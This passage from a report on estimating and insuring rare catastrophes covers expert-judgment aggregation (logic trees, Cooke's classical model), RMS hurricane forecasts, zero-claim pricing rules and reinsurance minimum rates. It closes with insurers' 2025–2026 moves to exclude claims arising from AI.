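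Some low estimates have held up well. Lottery odds are the clearest example, since the number of winners matches them. The American Delta rocket is a less clear example. Its designers replaced the parts that had failed in its predecessor, the Thor, which had lost five of its first ten flights. Benjamin and colleagues found that Delta's early failure rate was about what its known risks implied, so an estimate based on those risks would not have needed correcting for unknown ones.

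### How the choice of cases biases the lesson

Delta is much less famous than Challenger, so people who learn about risk from famous cases can get a skewed picture. Suppose analysts correctly estimate that each of 1,000 plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. They should expect about ten accidents over ten years. A historian who studies only those accidents may conclude that the experts were unreliable, because they had called each one very unlikely, even though every estimate was right. The evidence in the experts' favour is the roughly 9,990 plant-years without an accident, which get little attention.

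Benjamin and colleagues remove part of the selection bias by counting every flight and every reactor-year. Some remains, since people study the shuttle and nuclear power partly because of their accidents. Failed predictions are also a biased sample. People remember Ehrlich's and Snow's because they were so confident, while many correct warnings were forgotten after they led someone to fix a fault.

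Selection bias affects the measurement record least, because Bailey chose quantities that had at least five independent measurements with stated errors, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. Scientists may still remeasure a quantity more often when its value is in dispute. Comparisons in which laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the right answer or one another's results avoid this problem. Large disagreements were even more common in these comparisons, where about 12% of pairs differed by more than five standard errors.

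### The size of the correction

For engineered systems, Benjamin and colleagues turn the history into a guideline for how much to add to a calculated risk before a system starts operating. Expressed as a multiplier, it comes to this:

| System | Multiply the calculated risk by |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same system, with a steady failure rate | 1 |
| New, but with proven technology, little time pressure and safety put first | about 2 |
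| Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule weighing as much as safety | about 3 |
| New technology, strong time pressure and cost or schedule weighing as much as safety | about 5 |
| New technology, extreme time pressure and safety well behind schedule | up to 10 |

The last row comes from the early Soviet Soyuz family of rockets, and the "about 5" comes from the shuttle. Most of the evidence is from spaceflight. The guideline is deliberately cautious, since it doubles the estimated risk even for a rocket like Delta, which needed no correction. The multipliers assume a detailed analysis. The shuttle managers had not done one, and their estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of about 1,500. No multiplier is reliable for an estimate like that, so it is better to discard it and start from the failure rate of similar systems, as the range safety officer did.

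Scientific claims need a different correction, because the error grows with the confidence. Widening the range helps with moderate claims. On Shlyakhter's figures, a 95% range should be about twice as wide as stated for laboratory measurements and about four times as wide for forecasts of population and energy use. For very strong claims, a minimum chance of error works better. If 2% to 8% of pairs of measurements disagree by more than five standard errors, and usually only one of the two is badly wrong, then about 1% to 4% of careful measurements are badly wrong. The 1% chance of argument failure assumed in the earlier tables is therefore at the low end of what the record supports. The chance of a catastrophe that a scientist rules out can still be below 1%, because the argument-failure formula multiplies the chance of argument failure by the fallback probability.

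None of these corrections applies directly to AI catastrophe, which has no record of past trials and no detailed analysis of the kind the multipliers assume. There is even less evidence about claims of certain disaster. Apollo, Ehrlich and Snow show that such claims can fail, but nobody has collected a fair sample of them. The best available failure rate is therefore still the 27% of "sure things" that did not happen in Tetlock's study, most of which had nothing to do with disasters.

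## How catastrophe modellers combine experts who disagree

A historical failure rate gives a rough idea of how far to trust one estimate. Catastrophe modellers usually have several estimates, from scientists who hold incompatible theories, and have to give the insurer a single set of probabilities. All their methods weight each theory or expert, but the methods differ in who sets the weights and in the grounds for setting a weight to zero.

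### From rival theories to one loss curve

Expert opinion affects a catastrophe model mainly through the yearly rates of its simulated disasters. An error in how often storms strike affects every later step of the calculation.

Suppose scientists have two theories of how often large hurricanes strike a region. The modeller runs the simulation once under each theory and gets two loss curves, which show the chance that a year's losses exceed any given sum. If the chance of losing more than 50 million is 0.5% on one curve and 1.5% on the other, and the theories have weights of 70% and 30%, the blended chance is 0.8%. The modeller repeats this for every sum to get the blended curve, which is the arithmetic mean from earlier with unequal weights.

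The modeller has to average the experts' probabilities, not their loss estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, show why with an example in which one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives a range of 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the quantity to be. Averaging their probabilities keeps both ranges plausible.

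In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but combining their full probability distributions with equal weights gave a median close to 200. A few very high guesses affect the median of a combined distribution much less than they affect an average.

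### Logic trees

Earthquake scientists often disagree about several things, such as which faults can break together, how large an earthquake each can produce, how often it happens and how quickly shaking fades with distance. Modellers use a logic tree to keep track of the combinations. Each disagreement is a fork with one branch for each theory, and each branch has a weight, with the weights at a fork adding up to 1. A path through the tree takes one branch at every fork, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. Four forks with three branches each give 81 paths. The modeller calculates the yearly chance of each level of shaking for every path, then averages the 81 results using the path weights. The spread of the results shows how much the experts' disagreement affects the estimate.

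In the United States, nuclear regulators use a formal procedure to fill in these trees. A committee set it out in 1997 in NRC's *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis) to settle disputes between experts who interpreted the same sparse data differently. Under the procedure, named SSHAC after the committee, proponents present their theories at workshops and answer criticism. A smaller team then sets the weights, acting as impartial judges even of theories that its own members invented, while a review panel watches the process.

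The team's weights should represent the range of expert opinion, not agreement on one theory. The NRC calls this "the center, body, and range of the views of the informed technical community", meaning the favoured view, the spread around it and the outlying ones. Later NRC guidance refers instead to "technically defensible interpretations". This change matters for an expert with an extreme view, because the number of people who hold a theory doesn't determine whether it is defensible.

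If the team gives a branch a weight of zero, every path through that branch drops out. Suppose the yearly chance of shaking that would wreck a plant is 1 in 100,000 if the largest possible earthquake has a magnitude of 8.2, but 1 in 1,000 if magnitude 9 is possible. The weight on the magnitude 9 branch then largely determines the answer:

| Weight on magnitude 9 | Yearly chance of destructive shaking |
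|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,200 |

This is the argument-failure formula, with the magnitude 9 branch as the fallback. The Japanese forecasters in effect gave that branch a weight of zero before the Tohoku earthquake. The spread among the remaining paths does not reveal such an omission, because they all share it.

A team can't include every possible theory, so it has to give some of them zero weight. The procedure makes the team defend its choices in writing, so other people can challenge a zero before an earthquake proves it wrong.

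### Cooke's classical model

The weights in a logic tree come from judgement. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for calculating them from a test instead. Analysts have used his "classical model" to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

Besides the client's questions, each expert answers perhaps ten test questions from the same field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The expert answers each question with three values, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The true answer should therefore have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest value, 45% of falling between the lowest and middle values, 45% of falling between the middle and highest values, and 5% of falling above the highest.

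The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the shares that actually occurred, s, over N questions:

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate percentiles would get a D at least this large by chance. This probability comes from a standard statistical table for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means that the answers fit the stated percentiles well, and a score near 0 means that an expert with accurate percentiles would rarely get a fit this poor.

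An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ones:

I = Σ p ln(p/r)

Here r is the share of the plausible scale that each of the four intervals covers. The expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst can fix the cut-off in advance, often at 5%, or choose the one that gives the combined forecast the best score.

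In the following invented example, three experts answer ten questions. The third column shows how many true answers fell below each expert's range, in its lower half, in its upper half and above it.

| Expert | Share of the scale covered by the range | True answers | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 51% |
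| Moderate | 20% | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 49% |
| Very confident | 4% | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 0.0013 | 2.58 | 0.003 | 0 |

The very confident expert gave ranges a tenth as wide as the cautious expert's and has by far the highest information score. But six of the ten true answers fell outside those ranges, whereas an accurate expert would expect only one to. Equal weighting would give this expert a third of the influence. Here the expert's weight is zero, and it would be under half a percent even without the cut-off.

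Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, stresses that a high information score can't make up for poor calibration. This is because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. In the example, calibration scores differ by a factor of about 500 and information scores by a factor of five.

The moderate expert gets almost as much weight as the cautious one despite missing three answers out of ten. Ten questions are too few to distinguish bad luck from slight overconfidence. Like the quizzes, they can discredit extreme certainty but not confirm it.

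### Performance weights against equal weights

Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies done since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 5%. This result is the best reason to doubt many clients' assumption that everyone on a panel of qualified experts deserves an equal say.

Low scores could still reflect a bad day or an unlucky set of questions. To check, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert's answers came from many different people. If the experts didn't differ in skill, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of its shuffles. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that in about a fifth of the panels,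 the experts may be equally good or equally bad.

Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of 33 studies when the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result. This comparison is biased towards performance weights, since they had already been fitted to those questions. Cooke and colleagues therefore set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for many splits. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies.

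The gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges, which gave them much higher information scores than equal weights. Their average calibration score was slightly worse, 0.43 against 0.54, so an insurer who mainly fears being surprised might prefer equal weights. Performance weights also improved single best guesses only modestly. The simple average of the experts' middle estimates had an error 1.65 times as large as the best performance-weighted blend and 1.46 times as large as the equally weighted blend. Most of the improvement therefore came from blending full distributions. The equally weighted blend's error was only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted blend's, even though the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them.

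An earlier test was less favourable to performance weights. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one question at a time. Performance weights and equal weights both beat the best single expert, but performance weights no longer clearly beat equal weights.

The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their results support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

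The more serious problem is that testers almost never learn the answer to the question the client cares about, so all these comparisons use test questions, and a good record on those may not carry over to a disaster. Clients who want the method must also find suitable questions and analysts who can explain it. Cooke and colleagues think the analysts are harder to find, and Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

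### RMS's medium-term hurricane rates

Hurricane modellers traditionally based their estimates on the average number of storms since 1900. Then the 2004 and 2005 seasons cost insurers more than $80 billion, and in 2006 the three main modelling companies all introduced five-year forecasts, according to Clark (2009). Karen Clark built the first commercial hurricane model and founded one of the three companies, AIR. Another of the three, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), based its forecast on expert elicitation. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*, by the RMS modellers Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007), describes the method.

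In October 2005, a few weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS brought four hurricane scientists together in Bermuda. They agreed that the Atlantic was in an active period that would last at least another 10 to 15 years. For the Atlantic as a whole, they gave 90% of the weight to the years since 1995 and 10% to the average since 1950. For storms that strike the United States, each scientist estimated the chance that the yearly rate would exceed certain values, and RMS converted these chances into rates and averaged them.

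The combined forecast was 2.1 hurricanes a year reaching the US coast, 0.9 of them major, compared with averages of 1.7 and 0.7 since 1900. Different ways of weighting the four scientists changed this by only a few percent. Lonfat and colleagues checked the figure for major hurricanes by multiplying the forecast of 3.9 a year in the Atlantic by 27%, the usual share that reach the coast as major storms, which gives about one a year. But the 3.9 came from the same scientists, and only about 10% of major hurricanes reached the coast between 1995 and 2003. Using that share would have given 0.4 a year.

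The scientists later described the meeting less formally than RMS did. Pielke (2010), a science policy researcher at the University of Colorado, quotes an investigation by the Herald-Tribune, a Florida newspaper. One participant, Jim Elsner, told the paper, "We were just winging it". Another, Kerry Emanuel, said he would have been more sceptical if he had known what he learned later, while a third, Tom Knutson, stood by his assessment. Elsner's research suggested that the storms would shift north towards the Carolinas, and he had wanted to discuss where they would go, but the facilitator said there was no time. RMS put most of the increase in Florida. Lonfat and colleagues confirm that the meeting was too short to discuss individual regions.

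RMS repeated the exercise in 2006 with seven experts and got nearly the same rates. This was weak confirmation, since three of the seven had also taken part in Bermuda. By 2007 the experts were choosing among statistical models that RMS had prepared. Pielke took part in 2008 and complained that "a group of monkeys" would have given the same results, because the method had largely determined them in advance.

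#### Regulators

The higher rates raised expected yearly losses by 40% along the Gulf Coast, in Florida and in the Southeast, according to the insurance news site PropertyCasualty360 (2007). The increase drew the attention of state regulators. In Florida, a commission must approve any hurricane model before insurers can use it to justify their home insurance rates. Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007) reports that the commission's reviewers questioned how RMS had chosen its scientists and what it had asked them, and could not verify that the elicitation was an acceptable technique. RMS withdrew the forecast in May 2007 and won approval the next month for a version based on the average since 1900.

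Georgia also rejected the five-year models, but other states did not. Consumer groups called the models a pretext for raising rates. RMS replied that most researchers expected the active period to continue, and that the long-term average would seriously understate the danger. The chief economist of an industry body accused Florida of "wholesale denial over hurricanes".

The Florida reviewers were right that if a company picks four scientists who all expect more storms, averaging their answers can't produce a forecast of fewer. RMS was also right that using the average since 1900 is a forecast, because anyone who uses it assumes that the coming years will resemble the whole century.

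#### Forecasts and landfalls

Four hurricanes struck the United States from 2006 to 2008 and none in 2009 or 2010. None of the four was major.

| 2006–2010 | RMS forecast | Average since 1900 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hurricanes | 10.5 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Major hurricanes | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

Insured losses were also far below the forecasts. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2010), Clark's firm calculated that the three companies' models implied losses of $48.8 billion to $54.6 billion for 2006–2009. Actual losses were $13.3 billion. But Clark's own benchmark, the long-term average of about $10 billion a year, implied $40 billion, three times the actual losses. RMS objected that its rates were probabilistic averages, not predictions of the number of storms.

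RMS's reply is sound but limited. If storms arrive at random, the chance of five years without a major hurricane was 1.1% at RMS's rate and 3.7% at the long-term rate. The quiet years were about three times as likely if the long-term rate was right. That shifts the odds only modestly, so someone who had been confident in RMS's forecast could reasonably have remained so.

RMS later stopped using expert elicitation and now averages 13 statistical models, weighted by how well each would have predicted past storms. In 2017 the average fell below the long-term rate for the first time, by 6% for major hurricanes, according to RMS (2017). The forecast implied about three major landfalls in 2017–2021, but at least five occurred, starting with Harvey and Irma within months of the forecast. At the forecast rate, the chance of five or more was about one in five. RMS's forecasts were too high in one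 period and too low in another, and neither miss shows that its method is worse than using the long-term average.

### Objections to averaging models

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, argue that the way RMS combines its models is unsuitable for hurricanes. Their first reason is the shortage of data on large storms, described above. British regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to fail at most once in 200 years, but there are at most 120 years of usable hurricane data. Even a test of whether major landfalls average 0.66 or 0.9 a year would need about 80 years of new storms to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm.

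In the meantime, some models will look good by luck. Pielke (2009), in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*, compares this to a swindle in which someone sends football predictions to 65,536 people, telling half that one team will win and half that the other will. Each week the swindler writes again only to those who received the correct prediction, so after eight weeks 256 people have seen eight correct forecasts in a row. The 20 hurricane models he examined gave forecasts from 8% below the long-term average to 43% above it, so one of them was almost bound to do well. He also found that an average of 1.8 hurricanes struck the United States in years when the English FA Cup final had at least three goals, against 1.3 in other years.

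RMS says its weighted average would have beaten the long-term average over the past 50 years, according to InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*. But those 50 years contain only ten separate five-year periods, and the modellers already knew what had happened during them.

Roussos and colleagues also object that the weights depend on which of dozens of scoring rules is used. They learned from discussions with the industry that companies use different rules, which can favour different models. The Brier score, one of the most popular, is nearly useless for rare events. Suppose one model correctly puts a storm's yearly chance at 1%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The second model's estimate is ten times too low, but its average Brier score is only 0.8% worse. Its average logarithmic score is 25% worse. An insurer would need its own reasons for choosing a scoring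 rule, and that choice is almost as hard as choosing a model.

Their remaining objection is that averaging combines models that contradict one another. Some of RMS's 13 models treat the quiet 1970s and 1980s as part of a natural cycle, so they predict that quiet years will return. Others attribute those years to air pollution or volcanic dust that cooled the ocean, so they predict no return. Averaging the two produces a forecast that neither group of scientists believes, and it hides how far apart they are.

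An average can still be the right figure for some purposes, since the arithmetic mean suits rival theories of which exactly one is true. But the weights should then be the chances that each theory is true, and scores against past storms are a poor substitute. An insurer also needs more than the expected number of storms. Suppose two equally likely theories imply 0.5 and 1.1 major hurricanes a year. At the average rate of 0.8, the chance of eight or more in five years is 5%. Working out the chance under each theory and then averaging gives almost 10%, because most of the danger comes from the possibility that the higher rate is correct. An earthquake logic tree blends the theories' results rather than their rates, which is safer, as in Ord's example of the failing institution.

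Roussos and colleagues accept averaging when the models differ little, the data are plentiful and different scoring rules give similar weights. Bradley adds that insurers who accept averaging still face disagreement, because competing modelling companies publish different averages. An insurer that buys two models has two probabilities for the same storm and has to decide what to charge.

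## How insurers price a probability they do not trust

For some risks an insurer has no probability estimate, because nobody has modelled the event or made a claim for it. An insurer that put the probability at zero because the event has never happened would charge nothing for the cover.

### Events with no claims

Suppose an event has a fixed chance p of happening in each of n trials, which could be years, flights or policies. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it has not happened in any of them, statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, used earlier to work out how many error-free claims an expert would need. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use it. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side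 effect, the true rate is probably no higher than one in 1,000.

This is an upper limit, and people who mistake it for an estimate can rate a side effect that no trial patient had as more common than it is. The limit is also nearly useless for a short record. After five years without an event, the rule gives 60% a year, and the exact calculation gives 45%.

Goldman's *Bayes' Gift* describes how, in 1954, the chief executive of the Insurance Company of North America asked his chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, about the chance of two passenger planes colliding in mid-air. Longley-Cook knew of no earlier case, although two small airliners had collided over northern France in 1922, so he looked up data on other airline accidents. On 6 January 1955 he wrote that the company could expect anything from 0 to 4 collisions in the next ten years if conditions stayed the same. He concluded that the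 danger was "not so remote that it can be ignored" in pricing and that reinsurance "seems essential". Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two more collided over New York in 1960, killing 134.

His range of 0 to 4 collisions was likely to be right under most plausible rates. The chance of a count in that range was 99.6% if collisions averaged one in ten years, and 82% if they averaged three. The two collisions that occurred are therefore weak evidence of his skill as a forecaster. His advice to charge for the risk and buy reinsurance was sound at any of those rates.

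Gesmann (2015), in *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet*, gets a similar range from five collision-free years alone. He starts by treating every yearly chance between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then updates with Bayes' rule. This gives a 1/7 chance, or 14%, of a collision in the next year, with an upper limit of 39%. In the 60 years to 2015, 11 mid-air collisions each killed more than 100 people, a rate of about 18% a year, so 14% was a good guess.

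It was partly a lucky guess, as a standard actuarial formula makes clear. In 1918 a committee of American actuaries proposed it for workplace accident insurance, where many employers had too few claims to price on their own record:

new rate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × prior rate, where Z = n / (n + K)

The prior rate is usually the rate for the whole industry. K is the number of observations at which the insurer gives the customer's own record and the prior rate equal weight. If the industry rate is 2% a year and K is 20, an employer with five claim-free years pays for a 1.6% risk, and one with 20 claim-free years pays for a 1% risk. The rate keeps falling with each claim-free year but never reaches zero.

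Gesmann's calculation is equivalent to using this formula with K = 2 and a prior rate of 50%, or one collision every two years on average. Few insurers would have assumed that rate. With K = 10 and a prior rate of 10%, the same five years without a collision give an estimate of 6.7%.

Goldman also writes that Arthur Bailey, whose ideas Longley-Cook used, thought only a "suicidal" actuary would use the statistician Ronald Fisher's method. That method gives zero probability to events that have not happened. Many businesses file no claims, so premiums set that way would be too low to cover future losses.

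Fisher said that he could not judge the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion until one occurred. Albert Madansky, who had worked for Bailey as a student, took up that problem at the RAND Corporation with Fred Iklé. Madansky reasoned that unless the chance of an accident per opportunity was exactly zero, the total chance would become significant over enough opportunities. If each opportunity had a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, 10,000 opportunities over five years would bring the total to about 1%. In 1958 the two men persuaded General Curtis LeMay, whose bombers carried the weapons, to adopt new precautions.

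*Reinsurance Pricing* (Flower, Cook and colleagues, 2006), a guide by a working party of British actuaries, describes how an underwriter can price a contract with no losses on record. The underwriter can use the price of a similar contract, although that price may itself have been dubious. They can also fit a curve to the client's smaller losses and extend it upwards, which the guide calls "very hit-and-miss", or use a curve based on the whole industry's losses. A long record without losses is still informative, but the underwriter has to check how much business the client was exposed on in those years.

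### Pricing on the worst credible estimate

Kreps's formula, the expected loss μ plus a multiple ι of the standard deviation σ, gives the same price whether the probability rests on a century of data or on a guess. Bradley proposes a version that allows for the difference. The insurer should calculate the price for every probability it needs to consider and charge at least the highest:

price ≥ the largest value of (μᵢ + ι × σᵢ) over every probability i in the set

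Scientists would rank sets of probabilities by how confident they are that each set is right. They would have little confidence in a single best estimate and more in a wide range. The insurer then decides how much confidence it wants, which should depend on how much it could lose, and uses the smallest set that scientists hold with at least that much confidence. The example below is for a policy that pays 100 million, with a multiple of 0.1.

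| Confidence required | Yearly probabilities considered | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 2.0 million |
| Medium | 0.5% to 2% | 3.4 million |
| High | 0.1% to 5% | 7.2 million |

The best estimate is 1% in every row, so the rise in price comes entirely from doubt about that estimate. Better science can therefore make insurance cheaper even if the best estimate stays the same.

Only the top of each range affects the price. An expert who calls the event impossible can't lower the price while the set contains a higher estimate. An expert who calls it 99% likely would raise the price to almost 100 million if the set included that estimate. Bradley's rule is therefore only as good as the ranking that selects the estimates. Bradley recognises that including every candidate model would often produce prices no customer would pay, and that an arbitrary cut-off is no better.

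Competition usually sets the market price, so an insurer would mostly use the rule to decide which business to accept. Suppose hurricane cover in Florida and earthquake cover in Pakistan have the same best estimate and sell at the same price, but the evidence on earthquakes is thinner. The insurer should prefer the hurricane cover, unless it already has so much of it that adding earthquake cover would spread its risk.

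Doubt also gives insurers a reason to trade with one another. In Bradley's example, a cautious insurer needs another 7 million in capital to cut its chance of ruin from 5% to 0.2%. A reinsurer willing to rely on one model needs only 5 million to cover the same losses, so both can gain if the reinsurer takes them on. But if that model is wrong, the trade has moved the risk to a company that holds less capital against it.

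Bradley cites evidence that insurers and especially reinsurers charge more when probabilities are uncertain, but finds little sign that they model the uncertainty explicitly.

### An experiment with American insurers

How much more do they charge? Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), tested this in an online experiment with 80 people who worked for American insurers, about two-thirds of them actuaries. Each participant imagined working for a company that covered 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire. Severe damage to a home would cost the company $100,000. Two modelling firms gave their estimates of the yearly chance of such damage, in one of three forms:

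- Both firms said 1%.
- Both firms said that they could not be precise, but agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%.
- One firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%.

Each participant priced all three hazards and received a different form of advice for each. They gave the lowest premium they would accept for a one-year policy, leaving out administrative costs and the cost of capital. The averages below are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.

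| Hazard | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, one says 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

The average premium was 25% higher for the range than for the agreed 1%, and 30% higher for the disagreement. Both increases were statistically significant. Participants charged more for disagreement than for the range on floods (8.5%) and hurricanes (13.9%), but these gaps could easily be due to chance. On fires they charged 8.3% less for disagreement, a gap that was only just significant. Results for a 20-year policy were similar overall.

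Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. They read the higher premiums as aversion to ambiguity. But if each firm is equally likely to be right, the chance of damage is the arithmetic mean, 1.25%, and the expected loss is $1,250 instead of $1,000. Averaging the two estimates therefore raises the premium by 25% even if insurers have no aversion to ambiguity.

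On that reading, participants charged 28% above the expected loss both when the firms agreed on 1% and when they gave a range, and 33% above it when the firms disagreed. Averaging explains all of the increase for the range and about five-sixths of it for disagreement.

The medians are consistent with more aversion to uncertainty. The median premium was $1,000 for the agreed 1%, equal to the expected loss, but $1,500 for the range and $1,925 for disagreement. The latter two are 20% and 54% above $1,250.

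Cabantous and colleagues tested for averaging and still found aversion, but they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. They reported that insurers charged an average of $632 above the expected loss for the agreed estimate, $982 for the range and $948 for disagreement. Subtracting $1,250 instead reduces the last two to $857 and $823. Both are still higher than $632, but as a share of the expected loss the three are close, at 63%, 69% and 66%. The experiment shows that insurers charge more when the probability is uncertain. It doesn't show how much of the extra is due to aversion, and the answer depends on whether one looks at averages or medians.

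An insurer also has a sound reason to charge more when it doubts a probability, because an error would affect all 1,000 homes at once. If the firm that estimated 2% is right, the insurer should expect $2 million a year in claims but would collect only about $1.7 million at the average premium under disagreement. Bradley's rule, with both firms' estimates in the set, would require more than $2,000 per home. The median flood premium under disagreement was $2,000, which would cover expected claims at the higher estimate but add nothing for volatility.

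The participants interpreted disagreement between the firms differently for fires and hurricanes. For fires, all of them considered both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, disagreement made almost no difference, and 52% thought it was unusual for two firms to agree on a precise 1%. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires but much less on hurricanes, so they may have been suspicious of precise agreement on hurricanes.

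The participants volunteered through trade associations, more than three-quarters had been in their jobs for five years or less, and no money was at stake. The two estimates also differed by only a factor of four, far less than LeCun's and Yampolskiy's differ.

### Minimum prices

For very unlikely losses, reinsurers often stop using the probability to set the price. They sell cover in layers, each of which pays for losses between two limits, such as the $100 million of losses above the first $900 million. The rate on line is the premium divided by the most the layer can pay. Many reinsurers refuse to sell below a minimum rate on line, however remote the loss. Insurance Insider's *Consensus emerges of new 2% minimum RoL* reported one such minimum for property catastrophe cover, though these minimums change with the market.

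If a model gives a $100 million layer one chance in 100,000 of paying out in full each year, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. At a 2% floor, the premium is $2 million, which is 2,000 times the expected loss. The next table compares the floor with Kreps's formula, again with a multiple of 0.1.

| Stated yearly chance | Expected loss | Price by formula | Price with a 2% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
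| 10% | $10 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| 1% | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $416,000 | $2 million |
| 0.01% | $10,000 | $110,000 | $2 million |
| 0.001% | $1,000 | $33,000 | $2 million |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $2 million |

With these numbers, the floor means that the reinsurer charges as much for any risk below about 1% as for a 1% risk. A buyer who persuades the reinsurer that the true chance is one in a million, or zero, gets no discount. The floor also protects the reinsurer against large mistakes. NASA managers' estimate of the shuttle's risk was too low by a factor of about 1,500. If the one-in-a-million estimate were too low by the same factor, the expected loss would be about $1.5 million instead of $1,000, and the premium would still cover it.

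Most of a floor price pays for capital, because the reinsurer may have to pay out $100 million however unlikely that is. The price therefore does not mean that the reinsurer believes the chance is 2%. Flower and colleagues give a rough calculation for a layer with a 1% chance of loss. The reinsurer sets aside capital equal to 75% of the limit and wants a 12% return on it, which comes to 9% of the limit. Adding 1% for expected claims gives a minimum rate on line of 10%. If the chance of loss were one in 100,000, the same calculation would still give about 9%, so the probability barely affects the price when it is this low.

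A $2 million premium can give a 12% return on at most about $17 million of capital, and it also has to cover staff and brokers. A reinsurer can justify holding so little capital against a $100 million layer only if its other contracts are unlikely to lose money in the same year. It could accept the 2% floor whether it believed the chance of loss was one in a million or one in 200, so the price puts only a loose upper limit on the probability it believes.

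Flower and colleagues admit that underwriters usually have no such calculation behind their floors, and that the calculation sometimes shows a floor is too low. Brokers may also insist that a reinsurer take a poorly paid layer to get a share of a better one, which makes the price of a single layer even harder to interpret. For ordinary layers, Flower and colleagues suggest that a 10% rate on line probably means a yearly chance of loss of 5% or less.

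Flower and colleagues say insurers pay much more than the expected loss for cover because a typical buyer can't afford the loss being covered, and because a model that shows no losses that large doesn't prove there is no exposure. One of their examples is the risk that the buyer's own model is too optimistic and a disaster exceeds all its cover, which they say Hurricane Katrina showed could happen. A buyer who pays more for this reason is protecting itself against argument failure.

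Catastrophe cover costs more per dollar of expected loss when the loss is less likely. Fu and Khury's *Optimal Layers for Catastrophe Reinsurance* cites a 2001 study by the economist Kenneth Froot in which premiums for some high layers were up to 20 times the expected loss. Doubt about the probability could explain this, but so could the formula alone. As the probability falls, the standard deviation shrinks more slowly than the expected loss, so the formula price in the table rises from twice the expected loss at 1% to 11 times at 0.01%, even though neither probability is in doubt.

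Froot compared eight explanations for why insurers buy so little reinsurance against the largest disasters, and found the strongest support for limits on supply, including reinsurers' market power and a shortage of capital. Fu and Khury, both actuaries, add that no reinsurer is big enough to spread catastrophe risk fully. Many insurers respond by buying lower layers of cover, which are more likely to pay out, and keeping the most extreme losses themselves.

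### Limits, exclusions and public backstops

An insurer that doubts even its range of probabilities can limit what it might have to pay. Flower and colleagues work through a contract with expected claims of about 81% of the premium. Capping total claims at twice the premium reduces expected claims only to 78%, so under the model the cap is worth a discount of about 3%. An insurer that distrusts the model should value the cap more, because it removes the very large losses that the model predicts least reliably.

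An exclusion removes a whole type of loss from the policy. The insurer then doesn't need to estimate the probability of that loss, so an exclusion is poor evidence of how likely the insurer thinks the loss is. Insurers exclude war from most policies, even in countries where war is very unlikely, because a war could bankrupt them.

In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US state regulators to approve wording that would let them exclude claims arising from AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its wording yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for the industry, wrote optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. These measures deal with lawsuits over matters such as false statements by chatbots and are not predictions about human extinction.

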